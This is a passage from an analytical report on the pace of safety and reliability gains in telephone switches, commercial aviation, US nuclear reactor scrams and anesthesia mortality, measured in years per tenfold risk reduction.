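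The computer accounted for only a small part of a large switch's total cost, so according to Toy the designers of the No. 1 ESS put reliability and performance ahead of cost. They economized more on later models. The No. 1A processor, which entered service in 1976, used two spare blocks of program memory to cover as many as 20 working ones, instead of duplicating all of them. The system could reload a lost program from disk in less than a second, so this cheaper design could still meet the same reliability requirement.

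Labor was a continuing expense. Every No. 4 ESS switch had staff on duty around the clock, and engineers analyzed each incident that affected service. Bell later found that one maintenance center could serve up to six switches, which reduced staffing needs and improved performance.

Telephone service has since spread to other kinds of network. The FCC (2004) extended mandatory outage reporting from wireline companies to wireless, cable and satellite providers. Comparable public figures for 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear whether a mobile or internet call today is more likely to go through than a wireline call was in the 1990s.

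## How quickly did flying become safer?

Since around 1970, the risk of dying on a commercial flight has fallen tenfold about every 30 years. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured this risk in deaths per boarding, where a boarding is one passenger getting on one flight. They counted deaths worldwide, from deliberate attacks as well as accidents. *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, from MIT News, lists their results.

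| Period | Deaths per boarding | Nines | Years per nine since previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 5.5 | – |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 5.9 | 30 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 6.1 | 42 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 6.4 | 32 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 6.9 | 21 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 7.1 | 31 |

The risk fell 39-fold in the 47.5 years between the midpoints of the first and last periods. That is 1.6 nines, or 30 years per nine. The pace varied, but there was no lasting slowdown. If we measure effort in calendar time, aviation fits the claim that every nine takes the same effort, though 1.6 nines is a small range over which to test it.

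Barnett ignores distance because a flight's length barely affects its risk. Most of the danger is near the ground. Cruising takes up 57% of a 90-minute flight but accounts for 10% of fatal accidents, while landing takes up only 1% and accounts for 35%, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). Counting flights instead of boardings would overstate the risk to passengers, because flights with deaths tend to carry fewer people. Barnett notes in *Airline Safety* that such flights had an average of 62 passengers in 2008–2017, compared with 102 on all scheduled flights.

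### Early jets and recent years

Progress was much faster at the start of the jet age. Boeing describes "dramatic improvements" in fatal accident rates during the first decade, but shows them only in a graph. *How aviation safety has improved*, by the insurer Allianz, gives US figures of 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than two within ten years. That is at least 1.3 nines in a decade, or less than eight years per nine. The next twentyfold cut, to about 0.1 per million, took some 45 years, until around 2014.

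The 1959 rate is uncertain because there were so few jets. At 40 per million, 100,000 departures would have led to only four fatal accidents. But even if the true rate was half as high, it still fell tenfold in the first decade, which is a full nine of reliability.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade group, reports slower recent progress than Boeing or Barnett do. It counted one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

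| Measure | Periods compared | Change | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per boarding (Barnett and Reig Torra) | 2008–2017 and 2018–2022 | −42% | 31 |
| Fatal accidents per jet departure (Boeing) | 2006–2015 and 2016–2025 | −60% | 25 |
| Fatal accidents per flight, including turboprops (IATA) | 2012–2016 and 2021–2025 | −38% | 44 |

The slower pace in IATA's figures may be due to chance. One accident per 5.6 million flights amounts to only about 31 fatal accidents in five years, and the earlier rate amounts to about 50 if the number of flights was similar. With counts this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no progress to a pace of 22 years per nine.

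Later nines took more flights but not more years. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives the number of jet flights for every tenth year, from 1.8 million in 1965 to 35.2 million in 2025. Interpolating between these figures suggests that jets had made about 40 million flights by the start of 1973, 485 million by 2005 and 900 million by 2020. Deaths per boarding fell by one nine between 1973 and about 2005, over 32 years and 445 million flights. They fell by another 0.6 of a nine over the next 15 years and 415 million flights, a pace of 25 years and 700 million flights per nine.

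This is still much better than Duane's law predicts. Total flights grew about 22-fold while the risk fell 39-fold, so each nine took about a sevenfold increase in total flights, compared with at least a 46-fold increase in typical industrial tests. A likely reason is that Duane studied engineers fixing one product at a time, whereas airlines also bought new designs and changed how their crews worked.

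### Why one crash matters so much

IATA counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board in 2025, when airlines made 38.7 million flights. The averages for 2021–2025 were six fatal accidents and 198 deaths a year. Air India flight 171, which crashed after takeoff from Ahmedabad in June, accounted for 241 of the 2025 deaths. Another 64 people died on a regional jet that collided with a US Army helicopter near Washington in January.

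Fatal accidents are so rare that their yearly number varies a lot by chance. If the underlying risk produces an average of six a year, about three years in ten will have fewer than four or more than eight. The number of deaths varies even more, because a single crash can kill one person or several hundred. Barnett counted only seven deaths among four billion passengers in 2017, or 1 in 570 million. In 2025, airlines carried more than five billion passengers and 394 people died, or roughly 1 in 13 million. The two counts use slightly different definitions, but the 45-fold difference between these years is larger than the whole improvement since the 1970s. Although 2025 was the deadliest year since 2018, its risk per boarding was about the same as the average for 2018–2022.

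IATA also publishes a "fatality risk" that does not depend on the size of the airplane. It counts each accident by the share of people on board who died, so a crash with no survivors counts as one whether it kills 20 people or 200. This measure still changes sharply from year to year. According to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), it was 0.22 per million flights in 2021, 0.03 in 2023 and 0.17 in 2025. With 38.7 million flights a year, one crash with no survivors adds 0.026, about a fifth of the recent average.

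Accident counts also depend on what each source includes. For 2025, Learmount's *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* reports 11 fatal accidents and 420 deaths, while Boeing lists three fatal accidents and 67 deaths. Boeing excludes turboprops, and it left out Air India 171 because investigators had not yet determined the type of accident. Cirium's *Airline Safety Review 2024* (2025) counts nine fatal accidents in 2024, two more than IATA. Cirium's count was three times its count for 2023, yet 2024 still had the second-lowest fatal accident rate in the history of commercial aviation.

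### What made flying safer

Airbus sorts jets into four generations and compares their rates of fatal accidents, averaged over ten years.

| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, computerized navigation, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
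| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 |

In a fly-by-wire airplane, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and can block maneuvers that would cause a loss of control. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its airplanes made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. The figures for the first two generations also come from earlier decades, when airports, air traffic control and training were different. The third and fourth generations can be compared over the same ten years, but many of the older airplanes now carry cargo. Two of the three jets in Boeing's list of fatal accidents for 2025 were cargo airplanes, aged 32 and 34.

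Figures for particular types of accident are more informative. Terrain warnings are meant to prevent crews from flying a working airplane into the ground. The rate of such fatal crashes was 87% lower in the third generation than in the second, a gain of 0.9 of a nine. Fly-by-wire is meant to prevent loss of control in flight, which caused 91% fewer fatal accidents per flight in the fourth generation than in the third.

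The spread of computerized navigation and terrain warnings explains only part of the improvement. Over the last 20 years, the share of flights on airplanes with this equipment rose from 68% to 99%. If these airplanes had always been 87% less likely than others to fly into the ground, their spread would have cut the rate of such crashes by about two-thirds. The rate actually fell by 94%, so better versions of the equipment, better training or other changes must also have helped.

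The benefits of some other technologies are harder to measure. Boeing's and Airbus' records include only jets, so they can't show how much safer jets were than the piston-engined airplanes they replaced. (Regulators also allowed long ocean flights on two engines because engines had become more reliable.) Barnett attributes some of the improvement in safety to collision-avoidance systems, which warn pilots of nearby aircraft and tell them to climb or descend. Only one of the 31 fatal accidents in Boeing's list for 2016–2025 was a mid-air collision, but that doesn't show how many there would have been without the warnings.

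Airlines also began training crews to communicate and act as a team. This training, called crew resource management, began in the late 1970s after a series of disasters involving poor communication and rigid hierarchy in the cockpit, according to *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation*. Airbus says it became standard practice in the 1980s. Progress in Barnett's series was slowest between 1978–1987 and 1988–1997, so if the training had a large effect, either the effect took longer to appear or other problems hid it.

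Simulators let crews practice engine failures and other emergencies without risking an airplane. Learmount, who has compiled an annual review of airline accidents for 45 years, warns that simulators can't reproduce the fear and stress of a real emergency. Pilots' organizations want crews to fly manually more often on normal flights, but many airlines consider that unacceptable with passengers on board. Learmount says nobody has studied whether the benefits would outweigh the risks.

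Aviation is perhaps most unusual in how widely it shares the lessons of accidents. In 1974, TWA flight 514 crashed near Dulles airport outside Washington, killing 92 people. According to *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, a United Airlines flight had narrowly escaped the same kind of crash weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. After the TWA crash, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, created an industry-wide system for reporting such incidents.

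Investigations also spread lessons between countries. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, governments must investigate accidents and publish what they find. Regulators can then require every airline that flies the same airplane model to make the same repair. A joint team from the US government and the industry assigns each fatal accident to one main category, which helps it direct money and effort at the most common causes.

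This system still has large gaps. For accidents in 2019–2023, IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of reports as the treaty requires. The share was 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and 19% in Africa. Africa also had the highest accident rate of any region in 2021–2025, at 9.4 per million flights against a world average of 1.3. Missing investigations may contribute to that rate, but a lack of money could explain both.

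It is hard to find good figures for the cost of these improvements per flight or per life saved. Many of the improvements came with new airplanes, which airlines also bought to save fuel and carry more passengers, so it is unclear how much of the price to count as spending on safety.

### Do very safe systems stop improving?

In *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, ranks activities on a scale of fatal risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. Himalayan mountaineering is near the dangerous end, while scheduled airlines, nuclear power and European railways are at the safe end, beside a line marked "No system beyond this point."

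Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005), in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, explain why most fields stop well short of that line. They argue that industries use much the same safety tools, but differ in how much freedom they will give up. To become extremely safe, a field has to overcome five barriers:

- It must limit how much risk people can take in pursuit of performance.
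- Individual professionals must give up some of their autonomy.
- Professionals must become interchangeable, instead of working like craftsmen with personal reputations.
- Senior leaders must balance safety measures across the whole system, so that staff don't protect themselves from blame at the expense of others.
- The system must become simpler.

Airlines have made their pilots more interchangeable than most professionals. Passengers usually don't know who is flying the airplane and don't mind if the captain changes at the last minute, whereas surgical patients often choose their surgeon by name.

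Progress can also be expected to slow once a field has overcome these barriers. *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (Elvik and Voll, 2014) develops Amalberti's 2001 point that a very safe system has few accidents, with little in common, so people have less to learn from. Staff may also become less careful if they trust the remaining safeguards too much.

One in a million is clearly not a fixed limit on how low the risk of flying can go. Deaths per boarding fell below that level by the 1990s and have since fallen more than tenfold. Fatal accidents per flight are also below it, at one in 5.6 million. Even a limit of one in ten million would be too high. Barnett and Reig Torra divide countries into three groups by safety record. In each of the two safer groups, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil, the risk of death in 2018–2022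 was about 1 in 80 million boardings.

That estimate depends heavily on one accident. Of the 153 passengers who died in the two safer groups, 123 were on a China Eastern flight that crashed in 2022. Without that crash, the risk would have been about 1 in 400 million. A second crash like it would have raised the risk to about 1 in 44 million.

Amalberti could still be right that progress slows down. IATA's five-year average for fatality risk fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, and it was still 0.12 in 2025. Learmount also finds that the annual figures have stayed fairly constant, at their best level ever, for about ten years. But if the risk had kept falling by 7% a year, as it has over the long run in Barnett's series, there would be roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing no drop between 2015–2019 and 2021–2025. The plateau is therefore weak evidence that progress has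 stopped, and it would take several more years of data to find out whether it has.

Elvik and Voll found that Norwegian railways had only two major accidents in the 50 years to 2011, and the rates of most types of railway accident fell by 3% to 5% a year. That is between 46 and 77 years per nine, slower than aviation. With so few major accidents to learn from, the railways have collected reports of smaller incidents, which rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. It is unclear whether hazards became more common, staff became better at noticing them, or people became more willing to report them.

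Flying could become much safer worldwide even if the safest airlines stopped improving. In 2018–2022, the risk per boarding in the most dangerous group of countries was about 1 in 2.2 million, 36.5 times as high as in the safest group. If those countries caught up with the safest group, the world average would improve from 1 in 13.7 million to about 1 in 80 million. That is a gain of almost 0.8 of a nine, equal to about 23 years of progress at the historical pace.

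## How far did unplanned reactor shutdowns fall after Three Mile Island?

In 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, safety equipment at the typical US reactor triggered 7.3 automatic emergency shutdowns. By 2000 these shutdowns were about 13 times rarer, a pace of 18 years per nine (a tenfold reduction). Progress then slowed, and there was hardly any between the late 2010s and 2025.

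### A warning, not an accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, defines a scram in *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* as a sudden shutdown, usually by rapid insertion of control rods, which stop the chain reaction. Either the protection system or an operator can start one. A scram harms nobody by itself, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so the plant must keep cooling it. At Three Mile Island the reactor scrammed as designed, but the core then lost cooling and part of it melted.

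An unplanned scram means that something has gone wrong, and it also puts the cooling systems to the test. The risk of a damaged core is roughly a sum over the different kinds of trouble:

core-damage frequency = Σ (how often the trouble occurs × chance that cooling then fails).

In March 2024, for example, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, and the reactor had an emergency shutdown. A diesel generator restored power to the safety equipment that had lost it, and the plant's fire brigade put out the fire in 41 minutes. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, estimates that such an event has about a 6 in a million chance of damaging the core.

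Engineers track scrams because they can't measure the accident rate directly. For *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, ran NRC risk models for six common reactor types and found an average of about one damaged core per 90,000 reactor-years. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 270,000 reactor-years without an accident, or some 2,800 years with the 94 reactors now licensed to operate.

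### Fast progress, then slow

The 1980 figure is a median that NEI takes from industry data. By 1998 the median was zero, meaning at least half of all reactors had no automatic scrams that year. A median of zero would imply infinitely many nines of reliability, so later progress has to be measured with averages. *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*, from the NRC, gives the average number of automatic scrams per reactor from 1999 to 2008. NEI also counts all unplanned scrams, manual and automatic, from 1988 to 2019. For recent years, NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a log on a website for nuclear workers, compiles the NRC's event reports.

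| Measure | Periods compared | Change | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scrams per reactor per year | 1980 and 1999–2001 | 7.3 to 0.58 | 18 |
| Automatic scrams per reactor per year | 1999–2001 and 2006–2008 | 0.58 to 0.36 | 35 |
| All US scrams per year | 1988–1990 and 1998–2000 | 254 to 91 | 22 |
| All US scrams per year | 1998–2000 and 2017–2019 | 91 to 43 | 59 |
| All US scrams per year | 2017–2019 and 2021–2025 | 43 to 41 | About 200 |

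The first row is rough because it compares a median with an average. But Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) also reports a drop of almost 90% between 1980 and 1995, which works out to a little over 15 years per nine. From 1980 to 2006–2008, the chance that a reactor would scram automatically on a given day fell from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000, a gain of 1.3 nines.

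The last row slightly overstates recent progress because some reactors have closed. Idaho National Laboratory's *Reactor Years by Fiscal Year* (2023) shows that US reactors ran for a combined 91.6 years per calendar year in 2017–2019 and 86.5 in 2022. The scram rate was about 0.47 per year of running time in both periods. Because the counts are small, the true pace could still have been as fast as 42 years per nine.

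Scrams appear to have fallen in 2026. NukeWorker had logged only 19 by November 10, when the recent average would have led to about 35, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. But INPO, the industry's own safety body, reports that scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, so this improvement may not last either.

Reliability growth models predict a slowdown of this kind, because the US reactor fleet, unlike air traffic, has stopped growing.

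### Peer pressure

Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island, because they recognized that one company's failure would hurt all of them. Every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

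When something goes wrong at a plant, the operator has to send INPO a report, within six business days in the most urgent cases. INPO's analysts look for lessons that apply elsewhere. If the problem is serious and widespread, INPO issues recommendations that every member must act on, and visiting teams later check whether the changes worked.

Each plant receives a major visit about every two years. A full peer review involves 18 to 25 experts, who watch maintenance work and see how control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO scores each plant from 1 to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive the result. It also sends its evaluations to the industry's mutual insurer, and they affect members' premiums. If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO can go to the company's board and eventually suspend the company's membership.

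INPO keeps the results for individual plants confidential so that staff will speak frankly, whereas aviation relies on published accident investigations. The American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) explains that a station with three reactors can still compare them with one another, and the company's head office can compare its plants with the whole industry. The NRC publishes its own performance indicators for every plant.

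Much of the work to prevent scrams involves ordinary equipment outside the reactor. NEI credits part of the decline in scrams to INPO's focus on parts whose failure alone can shut down a reactor. Around 2003, problems with main generators were causing about five scrams a year, up from two. INPO began sending specialist teams to plants in 2004 and suspended the visits once performance improved. When scrams rose again in 2024, INPO's analysts traced much of the increase to four systems, including those that supply water to make steam and those that turn steam into electricity.

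An NRC rule also made plants monitor the equipment most important to safety and supported more maintenance while reactors were running. Such maintenance temporarily takes equipment out of service but makes it less likely to fail later. Some scrams also come from false signals, which better instruments or trip settings can prevent, but figures for how much these improvements contributed are hard to find.

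The fall in shutdowns can't be credited to INPO alone. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also stationed at least two inspectors at every site, required plants to report serious events immediately and published more information about their performance. According to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, modeling at MIT in 1998 found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every US nuclear utility joined INPO, so there was no group of similar plants outside it for comparison.

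### Did reliability pay for itself?

Reactors produced far more electricity as scrams became rarer. The table shows the capability factor, the share of a plant's maximum output that it can produce.

| Year | Capability factor | Share of output lost | Years per nine since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 62.7% | 37.3% | – |
| 1995 | 82.6% | 17.4% | 45 |
| 2000 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 17 |
| 2018 | 93.4% | 6.6% | 139 |

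A plant that went from 62.7% to 93.4% would produce 49% more electricity with the same reactor. Much of a nuclear plant's cost stays the same however much it runs, so this extra output was very valuable.

Fewer scrams account for only part of the gain. In the last five years, reactors have taken about 11 days on average to return to 95% power after a scram, according to NukeWorker. If recovery took as long in the past, 213 fewer scrams a year than in 1988–1990 adds about six percentage points to the fleet's output. Faster refueling also helped a great deal, with the average refueling shutdown now about a third as long as it was in the 1990s.

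Jeff Place of INPO told E&E News that recovering from even a very simple scram costs roughly $10 million. At that cost, preventing 11 scrams a year would cover INPO's budget of about $110 million, and 213 fewer scrams a year would save about $2.1 billion.

That comparison leaves out what utilities spent on extra staff, training and equipment. Consistent figures for operating costs since 1980 are scarce, so it is hard to subtract the cost of reliability from the value of the extra electricity. The early improvements probably paid for themselves, given how much output reactors were losing. The case is weaker for the later ones, since a perfect plant would produce only 7% more than the typical plant did in 2018.

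Hausman (2011), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied safety after utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Earlier research had found that these plants generated much more electricity after the sale. Some policymakers feared that companies seeking profit would neglect safety, while others expected them to manage reactors better because shutdowns are expensive. Hausman (2014) reports that safety was no worse after deregulation. Running a reactor for profit therefore seems compatible with running it safely, at least when both the NRC and INPO supervise it.

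### Do fewer scrams mean safer reactors?

A company that loses $10 million from every scram also has a reason to avoid scrams that its plant needs, and ratings and insurance add to that incentive. An operator who waits to see whether a problem clears up may improve the plant's record while increasing the danger.

This concern has already affected how the NRC measures performance. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), an NEI proposal, describes an early indicator that counted scrams in which a plant lost its normal means of removing heat. Critics worried about its effect on operators' decisions, and plants disagreed about what to count. The NRC replaced it with a count of scrams "with complications," but could not tie the threshold for concern to core-damage risk. NEI now wants to drop this indicator too, arguing that inspectors already follow up every unplanned scram. That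 would leave an indicator that counts a harmless false alarm the same as a serious loss of cooling.

The 1980 figure covers only automatic scrams, so an operator who shuts down a reactor just before the protection system would have done so lowers the count without making the plant safer. Manual scrams make up 40% of the scrams in NukeWorker's log since 2011. With about 104 reactors in operation, the NRC's averages imply that automatic scrams fell from about 60 a year in 1999–2001 to 38 in 2006–2008. All scrams fell from 94 to 69, so the number of manual ones barely changed. At those rates, a tenfold reduction (one nine) would take 35 years for automatic scrams and 53 for all scrams. Operators may have been stepping in earlier, or automatic scrams may have been easier to prevent.

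The NRC's current indicator avoids this problem by counting both automatic and manual scrams. It reports them per 7,000 hours of running time, so a plant can't improve its rate just by staying shut down. The Canadian regulator's *Performance Indicator Data Sheet* uses the same unit but counts only automatic scrams.

Estimated core-damage risk has fallen along with scrams. NEI reports a tenfold drop in the industry average since the early 1990s, but some of the drop comes from changes to the risk models rather than to the plants. To separate the two, NEI ran the NRC's current models with both old and new data on equipment failures and on the events that lead to scrams. The estimated risk fell by a factor of 4.3 on average, a rate of roughly 43 years per nine. This may understate the improvement, because the comparison leaves out new safety hardware and better procedures.

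The number of scrams fell by a factor of 4.4 between 1991–1993 and 2017–2019, and the modeled risk fell by almost the same factor. This match is weak evidence that scrams are a good guide to safety, because the models use the frequency of such events to calculate the risk. The drop in these events would have cut the estimated risk about threefold even if equipment had become no more reliable.

The NRC's precursor program is a better test because it examines what went wrong. It looks for events and equipment faults that raised the chance of core damage, generally by at least one in a million. (The Waterford fire fell below the higher threshold that applied to that plant.) Hunter counts 74 precursors in 2015–2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. But neither their frequency nor their total risk shows a clear trend within that decade. Two events, both of which began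 with a loss of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk.

Only two of the ten precursors in 2024 began with a scram. The other eight were faults in equipment that would have been needed in an emergency, and six of them involved backup diesel generators. Each generator fault lasted about three to nine months, during which the reactor could keep producing electricity. Diesel generators accounted for 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, tying the program's three-year record from 1990–1992, when US reactors scrammed almost five times as often.

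## How much safer did anesthesia become?

In rich countries, deaths partly due to anesthesia became about eight times rarer between the 1950s–60s and the 1990s–2000s, or roughly 44 years for each added nine of reliability. In the best-known account, the risk fell at least 40-fold in under 20 years. The two accounts differ mostly in which deaths they count. Anesthesia deaths are harder to identify than a telephone switch outage or a reactor scram, because patients die after surgery for many reasons and someone has to judge whether anesthesia was one of them.

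### From 1 in 1,560 to 1 in 200,000

Beecher and Todd (1954), in *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, examined the records of 599,548 patients at ten university hospitals from 1948 to 1952. They judged the primary cause of each of the 7,977 deaths and attributed about 5% of them to anesthesia, or one death per 1,560 patients (3.2 nines). They estimated that anesthesia caused 2.4 times as many deaths in 1952 as polio did.

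The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report on medical errors, gives a rate of one death for every 200,000 to 300,000 times a patient is anesthetized, compared with two per 10,000 in the early 1980s. If so, anesthesia would have added a nine of reliability in about ten years, much faster than flying has since the early jets. But the report's only reference for these figures is a 1998 article on how to learn from serious incidents, not a study of death rates.

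The low figure had also been reported before. A reply printed with a review by Keenan, in *From the Literature*, cites a British study and a Harvard study from the late 1980s that both found 0.05 deaths per 10,000 patients, or 1 in 200,000. The usual estimate at the time was 1 or 2 in 10,000.

In 2002 Robert Lagasse, an anesthesiologist, looked for evidence of the improvement. He found 23 published death rates from 1955 to 1992, ranging from 1 in 1,388 to 1 in 85,708. Only one study gave a rate as low as 1 in 200,000 for deaths caused by anesthesia alone, and it counted only deaths during the operation among fairly healthy patients. The Institute of Medicine may therefore have compared a narrow count with a much broader one from the 1980s.

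Lagasse also reported results from two hospital networks that gave 184,472 anesthetics between 1992 and 1999. Panels of about 40 anesthesiologists reviewed the deaths and judged whether a colleague's error had contributed.

| Deaths counted | Number | Rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths within two days of the procedure | 347 | 1 in 532 | 2.7 |
| Anesthesia staff's error contributed | 14 | 1 in 13,177 | 4.1 |
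| Error made a major contribution | 4 | 1 in 46,118 | 4.7 |
| Error contributed, and legal action followed | 3 | 1 in 61,490 | 4.8 |
| The same, among fairly healthy patients only | 1 | 1 in 126,711 | 5.1 |

The same hospitals in the same years can therefore score anywhere from 2.7 to 5.1 nines, depending on how failure is defined. The panels never blamed a death on anesthesia alone, so by the strictest definition the hospitals had no anesthesia deaths. Even the rate of 1 in 13,177 leaves out some failures an engineer would include. If a death involved a machine that broke down despite proper use, or a hospital with too few staff, the panels called the problem a system error and did not count the death as anesthesia-related.

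Jeffrey Cooper and David Gaba replied with *No Myth: Anesthesia Is a Model for Addressing Patient Safety*. The title defends how anesthesiologists work on safety, which could be a good model whatever the death rate. Gaba had already accepted in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care* (2000) that the size of the improvement was open to debate. He also warned that overall harm from anesthesia may have fallen less than deaths among healthy patients having routine surgery.

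### Why the rates disagree

Anesthesia is much more often partly responsible for a death than wholly responsible. In France in 1999, it was wholly responsible for about 0.7 deaths per 100,000 anesthetics and partly responsible for 4.7. *Epidemiology of anesthesia-related mortality in the United States, 1999-2005* (2009) counted 2,211 death certificates that listed a complication of anesthesia. Anesthesia was the underlying cause of only 241 of those deaths, so counting just those would add nearly one nine to its measured reliability.

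The death rate also depends on the denominator. The American death certificates give a rate of 8.2 deaths per million surgical patients discharged from hospital, or 1 in 122,000, but only 1.1 per million residents per year. Death certificates probably also miss cases, because the doctor who fills one in may not know that anesthesia played a part, or may not record it.

Comparing Beecher and Todd's 1 in 1,560 with the death-certificate rate suggests that each nine took 27 years. Using the Institute of Medicine's 1 in 200,000 as the later rate instead gives 24 years, and using Lagasse's 1 in 13,177 gives 50. None of these comparisons is sound, because each pairs rates measured by different methods. *Improving patient safety in medicine*, a Swiss review, has the same problem. It compares rates from separate studies, ending with 1 in 249,321 in 2005, and concludes that anesthesia has become 100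 times safer since the 1950s.

Sicker patients are far more likely to die from a mistake. Anesthesiologists grade patients from 1 (healthy) to 5 (not expected to survive the day). In Lagasse's data, errors contributed to the deaths of 1 in 42,000 patients in grades 1 and 2, but 1 in 1,800 in grades 4 and 5. A hospital that treats sicker patients can therefore look less safe even if its staff make fewer mistakes.

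Researchers also disagree on how long to keep counting deaths after an operation. Pignaton, Braz and colleagues (2016), in *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*, counted deaths only in the operating room and recovery room of a Brazilian hospital, and found none related to anesthesia from 2005 to 2012. Other studies follow patients for 30 days. *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery*, a 2024 analysis that pools more than 3 million anesthetics, reports that deaths from any cause around the time of surgery fell from 227 per 10,000 before 2000 to 46 since, a gain of 0.7 of a nine. Deaths within 30 days fell only from 346 to 292 per 10,000, which could be due to chance. Some patients may now survive the operation but die a week or two later, although the two sets of figures come from different studies.

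Better reporting can make a safer system look more dangerous. Australia has some of the best data on anesthesia deaths, and its published death rate rose from 1 in 79,509 in 1997–1999 to 1 in 56,000 in 2000–2002. Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Safety in Anaesthesia* denies that anesthesia became more dangerous in those years. It says estimates of avoidable deaths in developed countries still range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000, a gap of 1.3 nines. In Britain, an audit of breathing complications found 5.6 deaths per million general anesthetics. According to *Anaesthesia Impacts Perioperative Risk and Outcomes*, the true rate could be about 20 per million with unreported cases included.

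### The pace in rich and poor countries

*Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) provides the best evidence on the long-run pace. It combined 87 studies covering more than 21.4 million anesthetics. The table shows its results for rich countries, in deaths per million anesthetics. The years per nine are based on assumed midpoints of 1960, 1980 and 2000 for the three periods.

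| Role of anesthesia | Before 1970s | 1970s–80s | 1990s–2000s | Years per nine, 1960–1980 | Years per nine, 1980–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only cause of death | 357 | 32 | 25 | 19 | 187 |
| Partly responsible | 684 | 234 | 85 | 43 | 45 |
| Any or none (all deaths) | 10,467 | 1,982 | 1,095 | 28 | 78 |

Deaths due only to anesthesia fell quickly and then almost stopped falling, as we would expect from Amalberti's argument about very safe systems. But deaths partly due to anesthesia kept falling at a steady pace. One explanation is that once doctors had eliminated most of the mistakes that could kill a healthy patient, most of the remaining deaths were of sick patients, and anesthesia was one of several causes. The slowdown is uncertain, because the rate of 32 per million is based on only 50 deaths. Its 95% confidence interval, 24 to 42, overlaps the interval for the later period, 21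 to 30.

Bainbridge and colleagues also fitted a straight line through the studies from all countries. For deaths due only to anesthesia, the line implies an average of 43 years per nine. That average is useful, but a straight line can't show whether progress slowed.

Poorer countries made little or no progress on anesthesia itself. Deaths due only to anesthesia went from 101 per million in the 1970s–80s to 141 in the 1990s–2000s, and deaths partly due to it went from 432 to 467. The later rates were more than five times those in rich countries. Poorer countries may have lacked money for equipment and training, but their hospitals also treat more injuries and advanced disease, and the studies aren't detailed enough to separate these explanations.

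None of these rates adjusts for patients' health, which got worse over the decades, so they probably understate the improvement. Dutton (2018) suggests that surgeons use each gain in safety to operate on sicker patients and attempt more complex procedures, which keeps surgical mortality roughly constant at a level society tolerates. Mortality was not constant in Bainbridge and colleagues' data, where surgical mortality from all causes in rich countries fell almost tenfold. But harder cases may have offset some of the gains, which would fit both the decline in patients' health and the nearly flat 30-day death rate after emergency surgery.

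More recent studies often count cardiac arrests, which are more common than deaths and so give steadier numbers.

- *Anesthesia-Related and Perioperative Cardiac Arrest in Low- and High-Income Countries* finds that arrests related to anesthesia in rich countries fell from 2.3 per 10,000 anesthetics before 1990 to 0.7 afterward, a gain of half a nine.
- *Perioperative and anesthesia-related cardiac arrest and mortality rates in Brazil*, which covers 719,273 anesthetics, reports a 3.7-fold drop after 1990.
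- *Anesthetic-related cardiac arrest and its mortality* (2002) counts 144 arrests from any cause in 72,959 anesthetics at a US teaching hospital in 1989–1999. Ellis, Newland and colleagues (2014) found 160 in 217,365 over the next decade. The rate fell 2.7-fold, or 23 years per nine.

These results suggest that anesthesia kept getting safer after the 1980s, and may have done so faster than the death rates indicate. However, the last comparison includes arrests unrelated to anesthesia.

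### Monitors, standards and the oximetry trial

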